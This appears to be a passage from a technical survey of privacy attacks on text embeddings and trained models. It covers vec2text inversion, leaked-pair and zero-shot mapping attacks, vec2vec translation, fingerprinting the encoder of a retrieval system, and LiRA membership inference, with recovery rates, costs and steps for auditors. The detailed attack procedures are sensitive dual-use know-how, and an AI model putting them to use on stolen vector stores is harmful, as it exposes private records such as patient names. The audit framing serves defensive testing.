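This version of the search keeps one guess at a time and can get stuck, whereas beam search keeps several. With a beam width of 8, the corrector proposes 8 new versions of each of the 8 current guesses, and the attacker embeds all 64 and keeps the 8 distinct versions closest to the target. Over 50 rounds, this takes at most 3,200 calls to the encoder, or about 102,000 tokens for a 32-token text. At the 2023 price that Morris and colleagues quote, inverting one text would cost about one cent in encoder fees.

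Two experiments show that the corrections use the embedding. A corrector trained without the guess's embedding recovered only 4.2% of passages exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 52.0% for the normal corrector. The quality of the first guess hardly mattered. Starting from random tokens, the corrector recovered 50.0% of passages in 20 rounds, compared with 51.6% when it started from the inverter's guess.

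### The conditions behind the 92% figure

Morris and colleagues attacked two encoders. The first was GTR-base, a freely available encoder for search, and they trained its inverter on five million Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens. The second was OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, for which they used passages from web pages. All rows below use 50 corrections.

| Encoder | Length of texts | Beam search | Exact match | Token F1 |
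|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | no | 40.6% | 97 |
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | yes | 92.0% | 99 |
| ada-002 | up to 32 tokens | no | 14.8% | 87 |
| ada-002 | up to 32 tokens | yes | 60.9% | 96 |
| ada-002 | up to 128 tokens (81 on average) | no | 3.4% | 78 |
| ada-002 | up to 128 tokens (81 on average) | yes | 8.0% | 84 |

Beam search more than doubled exact match in every case but raised token F1 by only 2 to 9 points, so it mainly fixes the last few wrong tokens. Extra corrections were no substitute for it on the short ada-002 texts, where going from 20 corrections to 50 without beam search left exact match at about 15%.

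The exact-match rate falls with length even if the attack is equally accurate on every token. If errors were independent, an exact-match rate of 60.9% at 32 tokens would mean the attack got each token right 98.5% of the time, since 0.985³² ≈ 0.61. The same accuracy at 81 tokens would give an exact-match rate of about 28%. The actual rate was 8.0%, so the attack also made more errors per token on the longer texts. A separate inverter trained on longer passages produced the 81-token results, so length may not be the only cause.

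Tests on other collections show the same decline with length. For questions from Quora, which averaged 15.7 tokens, vec2text's output had a BLEU of 95.5, and it recovered 66% of the questions exactly. For news articles cut to 128 tokens, BLEU was 14.5. The kind of text also matters. At about 95 tokens, BLEU was 46.6 for one set of Wikipedia passages and 32.7 for another. At about 128 tokens, it was 25.8 for a medical collection, well above the news articles.

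An inverter can fail badly on text unlike its training data. Zhao and colleagues adapted vec2text to recover text from a single hidden state and tested it on clinical summaries. Some of its output was repetitive or unrelated to the patient.

The GTR-base inverter did better on the clinical notes with fake names, although it had trained only on Wikipedia. Morris and colleagues cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only notes with at least one name. Vec2text recovered 89% of the full names, though it got just 26% of the notes exactly right. Most of the recovered names came from the corrections, since the first guess alone recovered only 11%. One failed reconstruction changed "Rhona Arntson" to "Rhona Arpson", an error that anyone with a patient list could correct. The attack was best at recovering general words such as "arrived" and "transferred", and worst at specific medical terms such as "hypoxic".

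### Commercial encoders in 2026

Elaasar and Lopes published a test of newer encoders in November 2026. They trained vec2text on web passages for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, Mistral's mistral-embed and GTR-base, then inverted 800 texts of each of five kinds, nearly all new to the inverter in style. Every text had between 60 and 80 characters, or roughly a dozen words of prose. These are the shares recovered exactly, ignoring capitals and surrounding white space:

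| Kind of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

These figures probably understate what an attacker could do, because the search made at most five corrections and used no beam search. Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of longer Wikipedia passages from GTR-base embeddings, using an inverter trained on Wikipedia and a much more thorough search. So the low figure for GTR-base here, 9.0%, can't be because its embeddings hold too little information to identify a short passage.

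The table also doesn't show that OpenAI's encoder leaks more than Mistral's in general. Elaasar and Lopes trained vec2text once per encoder and warn that another run or another attack might change the order. They report no confidence intervals. Sampling error is about ±3.5 percentage points for the 47.4% and ±3 points for the 24.5%, not counting differences between training runs.

The health-related texts are questions and requests that contain words such as "symptom" or "vaccine", not medical records. Many probably follow stock patterns, which would make them easier to recover. When a language model reworded each general instruction without changing its meaning, exact match fell for all three encoders. This also suggests that the inverter favors common wording, though the reworded texts may differ in other ways.

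The study has no control with shuffled embeddings. The exact-match results hardly need one, since a model without the right embedding would almost never produce a particular 70-character instruction by chance. A control would be more useful for the study's other main measure, BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context. Scores were above 87 out of 100 for all prose, but without a score for mismatched pairs of texts, it's hard to tell how much of that reflects recovery rather than the similarity between any two English instructions.

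A small group could carry out this attack. Training both models for text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five graphics cards, and recovering a text from its embedding then took about four seconds. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) reports that later attacks need even less, such as a substitute encoder or a few leaked pairs of texts and embeddings.

### What happened when others repeated the experiment

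The 92% result has held up well, even though the original experiment had two faults. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems*, Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues (2024) found that 50.7% of the validation passages were also in the training data. The published inverter recovered 94.4% of 1,000 passages from the original validation set, and 92.2% after they removed the duplicates. The drop is only about twice its standard error, so the inverter was not simply reproducing passages from its training data.

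The other fault was that the original code left out GTR-base's final layer, so the experiment inverted vectors that a working search system wouldn't store. Without that layer, a search found a passage containing the answer among its top ten results 63.4% of the time, and 71.8% with it. When Zhuang and colleagues trained a new inverter on the correct embeddings, it recovered 90.1% of the non-duplicate passages with half as much training as the original.

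They also compared encoders that were equally good at search. In one pair, the only difference was that one encoder used the hidden state of a special token as the embedding, while the other averaged the states of all tokens. Vec2text recovered 50.0% of passages from the single state and 57.9% from the average, but both encoders found an answer in the top ten results about 75% of the time. The extra recoverable text did not improve the search, so it is a fairly clear case of residual information.

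Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, also confirmed the main result, with 94.0% exact match for GTR-base. Without beam search they got 59.1%, while Morris and colleagues originally reported 40.6%, and 52.0% in a separate experiment under what looks like the same setting. The figure without beam search is therefore much less stable than the one with it.

For ada-002, the reproduction's results depended on the inverter. The only public one was trained on passages of up to 128 tokens. On texts averaging 81 tokens, it recovered 8.1% exactly, matching the original result. On passages cut to 32 tokens, it recovered 4.8%, compared with 60.9% in the original experiment, which used a separate inverter for short texts.

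Seputis and Langerak describe this as sensitivity to length and say they have no clear explanation for the poor result at 32 tokens. Shortness alone can't explain it, because the same inverter had a BLEU of 95.1 on Quora questions, which are half as long. The inverter may do worse on the cut passages because they stop mid-sentence, while the questions are complete. Such endings would be rare in its training data if it was trained mostly on whole passages.

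Some results on unfamiliar kinds of text were also weaker in the repeat. BLEU on a biomedical collection was 8.6, against 22.8 originally, though on a set of texts about climate claims it was 54.8, against 44.9. The original experiments used as few as 90 texts per collection and possibly a different version of the inverter.

Passwords were a harder test, because their wording is difficult to guess from context. Without special training for this, the ada-002 inverter recovered 36% of 1,000 easy passwords, 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones. The GTR-base inverter recovered none. All its training passages seem to have been 32 tokens long, while the easy passwords averaged 3.5 tokens, so it may never have learned to write anything so short. In each test, the password was the entire text, so the results don't show how often an attacker could recover one from the middle of a paragraph.

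### Long documents

Morris and colleagues did not test texts longer than 128 tokens, although many search systems embed much longer ones. Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026, *ctELM*) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write out clinical trial abstracts, each from a single embedding. The abstracts averaged 304 tokens. A small network converts the embedding into a vector that Llama can process like a word. The training data included 190,654 abstracts, along with tasks such as summarising a trial or comparing two trials from their embeddings.

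They scored each reconstruction by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original's. The published vec2text model reached 0.70, or 0.77 after further training on the abstracts, while their best models reached 0.87. When they split the abstracts into sections and gave vec2text an embedding of each section, it reached 0.82 without further training. Search systems often split long documents in a similar way, so an attacker may need to recover several short passages instead of one long text.

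These scores are weak evidence of how much of the wording is recovered. Ondov and colleagues report no exact match in their main comparison, and the reconstruction of the painter's biography got a date and a town wrong despite a cosine similarity of 0.99. The comparison may also favour their own model, because they scored every reconstruction with the encoder that model was trained to invert, whereas vec2text originally used GTR-base.

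Another of their experiments shows that, as with images, a convincing reconstruction is little evidence that the original text was recovered. They averaged the embeddings of two unrelated trials and had the model write an abstract from the result. Two medical experts each compared such abstracts with real ones, and in 44% of pairs they mistook the invented trial for the real one. Guessing would have produced this mistake in 50% of pairs.

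### Running an embedding audit

The audit should start from the vectors the system actually stores. If the system shortens, rounds or adds noise to its embeddings, the auditor should train the inverter on embeddings altered in the same way. The missing layer in GTR-base did little harm to the published result, but a similar mistake elsewhere could make an attack look much weaker or stronger than it is.

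Next, the auditor draws test texts from the store, or from similar documents if the originals are too sensitive, and cuts them exactly where the system does. The inverter needs training texts of the same kind and range of lengths. If the store holds support tickets between 20 and 300 tokens long, it makes sense to report results for short, medium and long tickets separately, because a single average would hide most of the result. As with prompts, the auditor should also remove test texts that closely match a training text.

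Evaluators have to define an exact match before anyone sees the results. A sensible choice is to report two rates, one for identical strings and one that ignores capitalization, white space and punctuation. The comma in the painter's biography would count as an error only under the first.

For each kind of name or number, such as surnames, dates or account numbers, the auditor should record how many the attack recovered and how many incorrect ones it produced. The errors matter because an attacker can do little with a list in which most of the names are invented. Close misses such as "Arpson" should be counted separately, because an attacker may be able to correct them with just a patient list or telephone directory.

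*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that a language model given random vectors in place of embeddings still wrote grammatical text, and that repeated runs on the same vector produced texts with quite different meanings. The auditor can measure how much the inverter guesses with a shuffled control, which repeats the attack after swapping embeddings between texts of the same kind. Suppose the inverter recovers 140 of 500 surnames (28%) from the correct embeddings and 15 (3%) from the swapped ones. Then about 25 percentage points of the recovery rate depend on having the right embedding, and the other 3 come from common names that the inverter would have written anyway.

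Finally, the report should state the search effort: the number of corrections, the beam width, the encoder calls per text and the time taken. For a fixed running time, Seputis and Langerak recommend adding corrections before widening the beam, but they judged results by BLEU. If exact matches matter, the earlier results suggest using beam search. With 50 corrections and a beam width of 8, Zhuang and colleagues needed about four hours on one graphics card for 1,000 passages, or 14 seconds each, so testers have little reason to use a smaller search. The code for *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* includes ready-made settings for the length and password tests.

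### Why a low exact-match rate doesn't show safety

A low recovery rate may be due to a weak attack rather than to the embeddings. For 32-token texts embedded with ada-002, the recovery rate was 4.8% with a public inverter and 60.9% with another. An auditor who tried only the public inverter would have greatly underestimated the leak.

For long texts, the exact-match rate can be close to zero even when an attack recovers nearly everything. If an attack gets 97% of tokens right and its errors are independent, it recovers a 300-token document perfectly about once in 9,000 attempts. But the average recovered document has only nine wrong tokens, and a reader could easily understand it.

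A small test also can't rule out exact recovery of many texts from a large store. If none of 200 test texts is recovered exactly, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would be 15,000 texts in a store of a million.

An attacker who already knows most of a text doesn't need an inverter. Suppose a clinic writes its notes from a template, and the attacker knows everything in one note except the surname. The attacker can embed the note with each of 10,000 surnames and pick the surname that gives the embedding closest to the stolen one. If the note is 32 tokens long, this means embedding 320,000 tokens, which costs about three cents at the 2023 price. The auditor can run the same test and count how often the right surname comes first.

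An attacker who steals embeddings can also wait for better attacks. The bag-of-words attack and the GPT-2 decoder recovered no 32-token passages exactly from their GTR-base embeddings. Vec2text then recovered 92% of such passages. A company that tested its stored embeddings with the older attacks in early 2023 would have found no exact recoveries, but by the end of the year anyone who had copied those embeddings could have read most of the short texts.

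## Reading embeddings with little access to the encoder

Vec2text needs a separate inverter for each encoder, trained on millions of embedded texts. Later attacks need much less. *ALGEN* uses about 1,000 texts and their embeddings. ZSinvert (Zhang and colleagues) and *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) query the encoder but need no inverter trained for it. Vec2vec, introduced in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), needs only a large number of stolen vectors, and *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) offers a much faster version.

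| Attack | What the attacker needs | Queries to the encoder | What it recovered in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text | Query access | Millions for training, then up to 3,200 per text | Exact wording of many short texts |
| ZSinvert | Query access | Up to 900 per token written | Topic and about half the words |
| Zero2Text | Query access | About 2,180 per text | Topic, some names and short phrases |
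| ALGEN | About 1,000 texts with their embeddings | None, if the pairs have leaked | Topic, some wording, few names |
| vec2vec | Tens of thousands of vectors or more | None | Topic, sometimes a name or a diagnosis |
| mini-vec2vec | About 26,000 vectors | None | Translated vectors only; no text recovery tested |

### Learning a map from leaked pairs

Different encoders arrange the same texts in similar ways, so a simple map can convert one encoder's vectors into another's. ALGEN's attacker first trains a decoder to turn the embeddings of their own encoder back into text. This takes only public texts and about three hours on one graphics card. The attacker then embeds the leaked texts with their own encoder and looks for the matrix W that minimises

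Σ ‖aᵢ − vᵢW‖²

where vᵢ is the leaked embedding of text i and aᵢ is the attacker's own embedding of it. If V and A hold these vectors as rows, the least-squares solution is W = (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀA.

Here is an example with three leaked texts and made-up embeddings of two numbers each:

| Text | Leaked embedding | Attacker's embedding | Leaked embedding × W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.1, 1.1) |
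| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.9, 0.1) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (−0.7, 1.3) | (−0.8, 1.2) |

The formula gives a W with rows (0.1, 1.1) and (−0.9, 0.1), which misses every number by 0.1. To read a new stolen vector, say (2, 1), the attacker multiplies it by W to get (−0.7, 2.3) and passes the result to the decoder.

With a single leaked pair, the attack reaches a ROUGE-L of about 10, compared with 7 for random vectors. The paper calls this partly successful. With one pair (v, a), the least-squares map turns every stolen vector into a multiple of a, so the decoder gets nearly the same input whatever the target was. The attacker learns only how similar each target is to the leaked text.

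With 30 pairs, ROUGE-L passed 20. With 1,000, it reached 41 for two OpenAI encoders, compared with 54 when the decoder worked on embeddings from its own encoder. The attack recovered details less well. On OpenAI embeddings, its F1 scores out of 100 were 34 for organisations, 14 for dates and 22 for named entities overall.

In those tests, the leaked texts came from the same collection as the targets. Kim and colleagues instead fitted the map on 1,000 general web texts and attacked passages from MS MARCO, a collection built from web searches. The ROUGE-L score for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large was only 15.

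*Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) lists ALGEN as needing only leaked vectors, but the formula for W also requires the texts that produced them. An attacker who can query the encoder can make these text-vector pairs, and 1,000 of them would have cost less than a cent at the 2023 price. Without query access, the attacker needs leaked pairs. The earlier *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) also works without queries, by training a substitute encoder on leaked pairs, but it used about 8,000 of them.

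### Letting a language model propose the text

ZSinvert replaces the trained inverter with an ordinary language model. The model writes a draft one token at a time, and at each step the attacker embeds the possible continuations and keeps those closest to the target embedding. The attacker then has the model paraphrase and correct the draft, again keeping the closest versions. The search keeps 30 drafts and tries 30 continuations of each, so one step can take 900 queries. Only the correction model needs training, and it works with any encoder. It raised token F1 to 53 on one encoder.

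Zero2Text saves queries by using a second encoder on the attacker's own computer. At each step, the language model Qwen3-0.6B proposes up to 1,000 continuations, and the local encoder embeds them at no cost. A matrix like ALGEN's, but pointing the other way, estimates what the target's encoder would return for each. The attacker sends only the most promising drafts to the real encoder and uses the answers as new pairs to refit the matrix. The formula is nearly the same:

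W = (EᵀE + λI)⁻¹EᵀT

E holds the local embeddings of the drafts sent so far, and T holds the real encoder's embeddings of them. The term λI keeps the formula usable when there are fewer drafts than dimensions. The drafts increasingly resemble the target, so the map should be most accurate near it. For medical texts and text-embedding-3-small, the true text's local embedding, once mapped, had a cosine similarity of 0.61 to the target, compared with 0.32 for ALGEN's map, which was fitted on other texts.

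To choose between drafts, the attack adds two scores:

score = language-model score + c × similarity score

The language and similarity scores are both in standard deviations from the average draft, and c measures how well the matrix predicted the encoder's recent answers. A draft's total is its language score plus c times its similarity score. Suppose draft A scores 1.0 for language and −0.5 for similarity, while draft B scores 0.2 and 1.0. If c is 0.4, A ranks higher, with a total of 0.8 to B's 0.6. If c rises to 0.8, B ranks higher, with 1.0 to A's 0.6. The attack therefore relies mainly on fluency at first and gives more weight to the target embedding as the matrix becomes reliable.

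Kim and colleagues tested the attack on 200 MS MARCO passages and 200 medical texts. For text-embedding-3-small, ROUGE-L was about 26 on both, so the unfamiliar medical vocabulary did not lower the score. Roughly 10 of those points may not depend on the embedding, since ROUGE-L on the medical texts was still 9.7 when the researchers added enough random noise to overwhelm the target embedding.

One original passage describes BACnet as a communication protocol used mainly in building automation and the heating and ventilation industry. The reconstruction names BACnet and building automation correctly, leaves out heating and ventilation, and adds that BACnet is the most widely used protocol in the industry. A reader of the reconstruction would learn the passage's topic but couldn't trust any particular statement about it.

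The paper also reports a BLEU-2 score (which counts matching single words and pairs of words) 6.4 times as high as vec2text's. That comparison is weak evidence of how vec2text performs when fully trained, because Kim and colleagues trained it on 1,000 pairs instead of millions. The inverters that Elaasar and Lopes trained on web passages still recovered some Wikipedia passages exactly, so a well-trained inverter can work despite some change of subject.

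### Translating vectors without any pairs

Vec2vec is for an attacker who has a copy of a vector database but doesn't know which encoder produced it and can't query that encoder. The attacker also has another encoder and plenty of texts in the same language.

Translation is possible in this setting because the similarities between groups of texts can identify the groups. Suppose the attacker's own vectors form three clusters, about film, music and chemistry. Film and music have a similarity of 0.8, music and chemistry 0.3, and film and chemistry 0.1. The stolen vectors form clusters P, Q and R, with similarities of 0.3 between P and Q, 0.8 between P and R, and 0.1 between Q and R. Only one assignment fits, so the attacker can tell that R is film, P is music and Q is chemistry without reading any of the texts behind the stolen vectors.

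Vec2vec learns such a correspondence with neural networks. An input adapter for each encoder converts its vectors into a shared latent space, a common network processes them there, and an output adapter converts them into either encoder's format. Call the translation from the stolen space to the attacker's F₁ and the reverse translation F₂. Training combines four requirements:

- **Adversarial loss.** Discriminators try to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool them. Another pair of discriminators does the same in the latent space, which pushes the two encoders' vectors together there.
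- **Reconstruction.** A vector that goes into the latent space and back to its own format should come out unchanged.
- **Cycle consistency.** A vector translated into the other space and back should return to where it started. For stolen vectors x and the attacker's vectors y, the loss is E‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖² + E‖F₁(F₂(y)) − y‖².
- **Preserved similarities.** Two texts that are close together before translation should be close together afterwards.

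The adversarial loss alone isn't enough because it measures only whether the translated vectors look right as a group. A translator that swapped film and chemistry might satisfy this loss and also be perfectly reversible. The last requirement penalizes such a swap because it would put music near chemistry instead of film.

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two non-overlapping sets of a million 64-token passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. They then tested whether each translated vector was closer to the attacker's embedding of the same text than to those of 8,191 others. Across 14 pairings of encoders built on different base models, this was true between 82% and 100% of the time, compared with 0% without translation.

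This success would not have been visible from cosine similarity alone. Translations from GTR to another encoder, E5, had an average similarity of 0.83 to the correct vectors, but so did those from a baseline method that matched almost no vectors correctly. Dar attributes this to a large component shared by all of an encoder's vectors, which makes up roughly 30% to 70% of their length. A translation can get this component right and still miss everything specific to the text.

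Training is also unreliable. With two unrelated encoders, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed, compared with 14 of 15 for two related ones. The researchers kept the best of several runs, but a real attacker has no matching pairs to measure accuracy with and would have to choose a run by its training losses. The instability also weakens the finding that vec2vec fails when any one component is removed, since a single failed run could be bad luck.

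### What the translated vectors revealed

To infer attributes, Jha and colleagues embedded a list of possible labels with the attacker's encoder and looked for the labels nearest to each translated vector. They tested this on 8,192 hospital records from MIMIC, using 2,673 disease descriptions as labels. They counted an inference as successful if at least one of the ten nearest descriptions applied to the patient. The table shows results for a selection of encoder pairs. The last column gives the result of applying the attacker's encoder to the actual record, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

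| Stolen vectors → attacker's encoder | Correct match, Wikipedia | Correct match, medical | Disease found, translated | Disease found, untranslated | Disease found, true embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite → GTR | 99% | 60% | 19% | 11% | 88% |
| Granite → GTE | 95% | 8% | 36% | 13% | 100% |
| GTR → E5 | 84% | 1% | 9% | 9% | 97% |
| Stella → GTR | 100% | 56% | 22% | 9% | 88% |
| Stella → GTE | 100% | 100% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
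| E5 → GTE | 100% | 60% | 47% | 66% | 100% |

Translating the stolen vectors worked better than using them unchanged in 12 of 14 pairings of encoders with different base models, but it never found a correct disease for more than 36% of patients. Even that figure is hard to interpret, because a record can carry many labels and one correct label in ten guesses counts as a success. Naming the ten most common conditions for every patient might do as well, so an auditor should include that baseline.

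Stella, GTE and E5 all build on the same older language model, BERT, and their vectors are largely compatible without translation. In all six pairings of these encoders, untranslated vectors gave better results on the medical records than translated ones. The most successful attack in the experiment (98%) therefore required only another encoder from the same family and no translator.

The results for tweets are weaker evidence of a leak. With 19 possible topics, the topic nearest to the translated vector was correct for 24% to 38% of tweets. The true embeddings scored only 24% to 34%, so comparing a tweet with the name of a topic is evidently a poor way to classify it. A probe trained on labelled texts in the attacker's own space might reveal more when applied to the translated vectors.

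Jha and colleagues also ran ZSinvert on translated embeddings of 50 emails from the energy company Enron. They asked GPT-4o whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original, and for the best pairs of encoders it answered yes for up to 80% of the emails. Sampling error alone is about 11 percentage points either way, and picking the best of many pairs inflates the figure. "Any information" is also a weak criterion. For an email saying that an expense report was ready for approval, the reconstruction mentioned an upcoming expense statement with a garbled date. That reveals the topic, but a generic business email might pass the same test. A shuffled control, which pairs each reconstruction with a different email, would show how often GPT-4o answers yes when the two are unrelated.

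### A faster version with a linear map

Mini-vec2vec matches clusters directly, much as in the film and music example. It groups each set of vectors into 20 clusters, then pairs the clusters across the sets so that the similarities between clusters in one set agree as closely as possible with those in the other. One attempt is unreliable, so the method makes 30 and combines them. It then describes every vector by its similarity to the matched cluster centres, so that vectors from the two sets can be compared. It gives each stolen vector a provisional partner, the average of its 50 nearest neighbours in the other set, and computes the rotation that best maps the stolen vectors onto their partners. It repeats the matching and fitting 50 to 100 times, using the rotated vectors to find better partners.

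Dar split about 52,000 texts from Natural Questions evenly between two encoders. The method picked the correct vector out of 8,192 between 96% and 100% of the time for all 20 encoder pairings that Jha and colleagues had used. A run takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics card. The one difficult pair was GTR and GTE, which needed 30 clusters instead of 20 and was still occasionally only about 90% accurate.

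These encoders seem to hold much the same information in different coordinates, since a near-rotation maps between them so well. Using a near-rotation also avoids the heavy computation and most of the instability that made vec2vec impractical.

A more serious limitation of both methods is that, in training, the stolen vectors and the attacker's own came from the same collection, so they covered the same topics in the same proportions. The medical test has the same limitation, because Jha and colleagues trained the translators on Wikipedia passages before applying them to hospital records. A real attacker would need a large supply of Wikipedia-like vectors from the unknown encoder to do the same. An attacker who stole only hospital vectors would have to align them with whatever medical texts they could find, and neither study tests how well that works.

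The attack's success also depends on the size of the store. When the attacker had a million GTR vectors, vec2vec matched 81% of vectors correctly after training on 50,000 stolen GTE vectors, but only 1% after training on 10,000. A small company's store may be too small for this attack.

### Finding out which encoder a system uses

An attacker who can identify the encoder may not need translation, because they can download the encoder or buy access to it. Raelijohn and colleagues show how to identify the encoder by looking at which documents a system returns for a query, without seeing their order, scores or vectors. Their attacker has a copy of the document collection and knows that the encoder is one of 13 open models.

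The attacker builds a copy of the search system with each candidate encoder, sends the same query to the real system and every copy, and compares each copy's results with the real ones using the Jaccard index. This is the number of documents that appear in both sets of results divided by the number that appear in at least one. If the real system returns documents 4, 9 and 12 and a copy returns 4, 9 and 31, the index is 2/4 = 0.5. The attacker rules out any candidate whose index is below 1.

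When the system returned three documents per query, 1,249 of 7,433 ordinary questions (17%) each separated all 13 encoders. An attacker who asked ordinary questions at random would need about six on average to identify the encoder, and fewer if they also used questions that rule out only some candidates. With five documents per query, the share rose to 61%. All 11 strings of random characters separated the encoders, as did all 11 instructions such as "Short answer only". The chat model in a test system refused to answer random strings, but the system still displayed the documents it had retrieved.

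These results depend on the attacker correctly copying everything except the encoder. Many systems use a second model, a reranker, to choose the final documents. The paper reports that when the real system has a reranker and the attacker's copies don't, the attack still works, and its results with ordinary questions improve. But the attacker can then no longer rule out an encoder because its copy returns different documents, since a copy with the right encoder would often do so too. The same problem arises if the attacker splits the documents into passages of a different length. The researchers tested neither this nor commercial encoders. Requiring returned documents to have a similarity score of at least 0.5 stopped all the odd inputs from working, but 580 ordinary questions still worked.

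Someone who has stolen vectors may have an easier way to identify the encoder. The number of dimensions in the vectors rules out many encoders. If the attacker can also guess one text in the store, such as a standard disclaimer, they can embed it with each remaining candidate and look for a nearly identical vector among the stolen ones.

### Which attackers could use these methods

Many vector stores use a commercial or downloadable encoder, so an attacker can query the same encoder through their own account or on their own computer without the store's owner seeing anything unusual. This is the most realistic setting, and vec2text remains the strongest attack in it. Skipping vec2text's training saves more effort than money, since the embeddings for a large training set cost only tens of dollars. Zero2Text makes sense for someone who wants the gist of a few texts, but using it to read a million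 would take about 2.2 billion queries and cost around $1,400 at the 2023 price.

ALGEN suits an attack on an organisation that has a private encoder and keeps public and internal documents in one store. If the stolen records include document titles, the attacker can look up the public documents and obtain the pairs ALGEN needs. But the internal documents may differ in style from the public ones, and Kim and colleagues' result suggests that the attack would then lose much of its accuracy.

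Attacks on vectors alone matter mainly for private encoders whose owners assume that nobody else can interpret the output. An auditor can test that assumption with little compute by running mini-vec2vec on the store's real vectors and a public collection on similar subjects. The auditor has the original texts, so they can measure how often a translated vector is matched to the right text and compare inferred attributes with the true ones. If the private encoder started as a public model, the auditor should first try that model on the untranslated vectors, because the BERT results suggest that the two encoders may still be compatible.

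## Testing whether a particular record was used

In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker already has the whole record, such as a patient's file, unlike in the attacks described so far, where the attacker uses an output to learn about an unknown input.

A model's outputs can reveal whether a record was used in training because training makes the model more confident on the records it learns from. Each training step adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is −ln p when the model gives the correct answer probability p. An adjustment made for one photograph of a cat also helps with other cats, but it usually helps most with that photograph. The gap in confidence between training records and new ones is largest when the model overfits, meaning it learns peculiarities of the training records that don't carry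 over.

### Error rates and the area under the curve

A membership test gives each record a score and labels it a member if the score is above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test labels as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it labels as members. Lowering the threshold raises both. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

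AUC and average accuracy can both hide a serious leak. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) compare two hypothetical attacks. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random for everyone else, while the second is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first does real harm, because it is certain about a few people. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

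### From a loss threshold to LiRA

The simplest test, from *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), classifies a record as a member of the training set if its loss is low. Carlini and colleagues tried it on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The test was right about 60% of the time on equal numbers of members and non-members. But of the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, only 48% were members, because many photographs have low loss even on a model that wasn't trained on them. The test was reliable only for photographs with the highest loss, where the top 1% were all non-members.

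*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, so they can train a classifier to distinguish its outputs on those records (members) from its outputs on others (non-members), then apply the classifier to the target. On models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% for Google's commercial service and 74% for Amazon's. When Carlini and colleagues ran this kind of attack on CIFAR-10, it found only 0.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Like the loss threshold, it doesn't account for how hard each record is.

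The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, makes this allowance:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, each on a random half of a pool of records, so that every record is in about half of the training sets.
2. For each record, the attacker takes every shadow model's confidence p in the correct label and converts it to φ = ln(p / (1 − p)). Confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, but φ roughly follows a bell curve.
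3. The attacker fits one Gaussian to the values from models trained with the record, and another to the values from models trained without it.
4. The attacker computes φ for the target model and divides its density under the "in" Gaussian by its density under the "out" Gaussian:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

A Λ above 1 favours membership. Some papers, such as *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026), use log Λ instead, which ranks records in the same order. If the Gaussians are accurate, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test based on φ finds more members than thresholding Λ does at the same false-positive rate.

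Suppose the target model is 99% confident about two photographs, so φ ≈ 4.6 for both, and every Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1:

| Photograph | Mean φ when trained with it | Mean φ when trained without it | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 5.0 | 2.0 | 27 |
| Easy | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.93 |

If a model classifies an unusual photograph and an easy one with equally high confidence, that confidence is good evidence that the unusual photograph was in the training data but no evidence that the easy one was. A test that applies a single loss threshold would treat the two photographs alike.

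With 256 shadow models and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The loss threshold identified none on either. A version of LiRA that takes less compute trains shadow models only on data without the record and measures how rarely they reach the target model's confidence. Its true-positive rate at that setting was at most 20% lower.

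### Training that resists overfitting

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier tests attacked unusually overconfident models. With a training setup like the original one, LiRA identified 10.3% of the CIFAR-10 photographs used in training, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Standard measures against overfitting, such as distorting the training photographs in more ways, reduced this to 2.7%. Adding a second change, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, reduced it to 0.5%. The classifier's accuracy on new photographs rose from 93.6% to 94.1% with the first change and to 97.0% with both.

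These figures slightly overstate the protection because they come from a version of LiRA that estimates a separate variance for each record. A version that uses a single variance for all records worked better against the improved models, identifying 3.5% and 0.8% of members.

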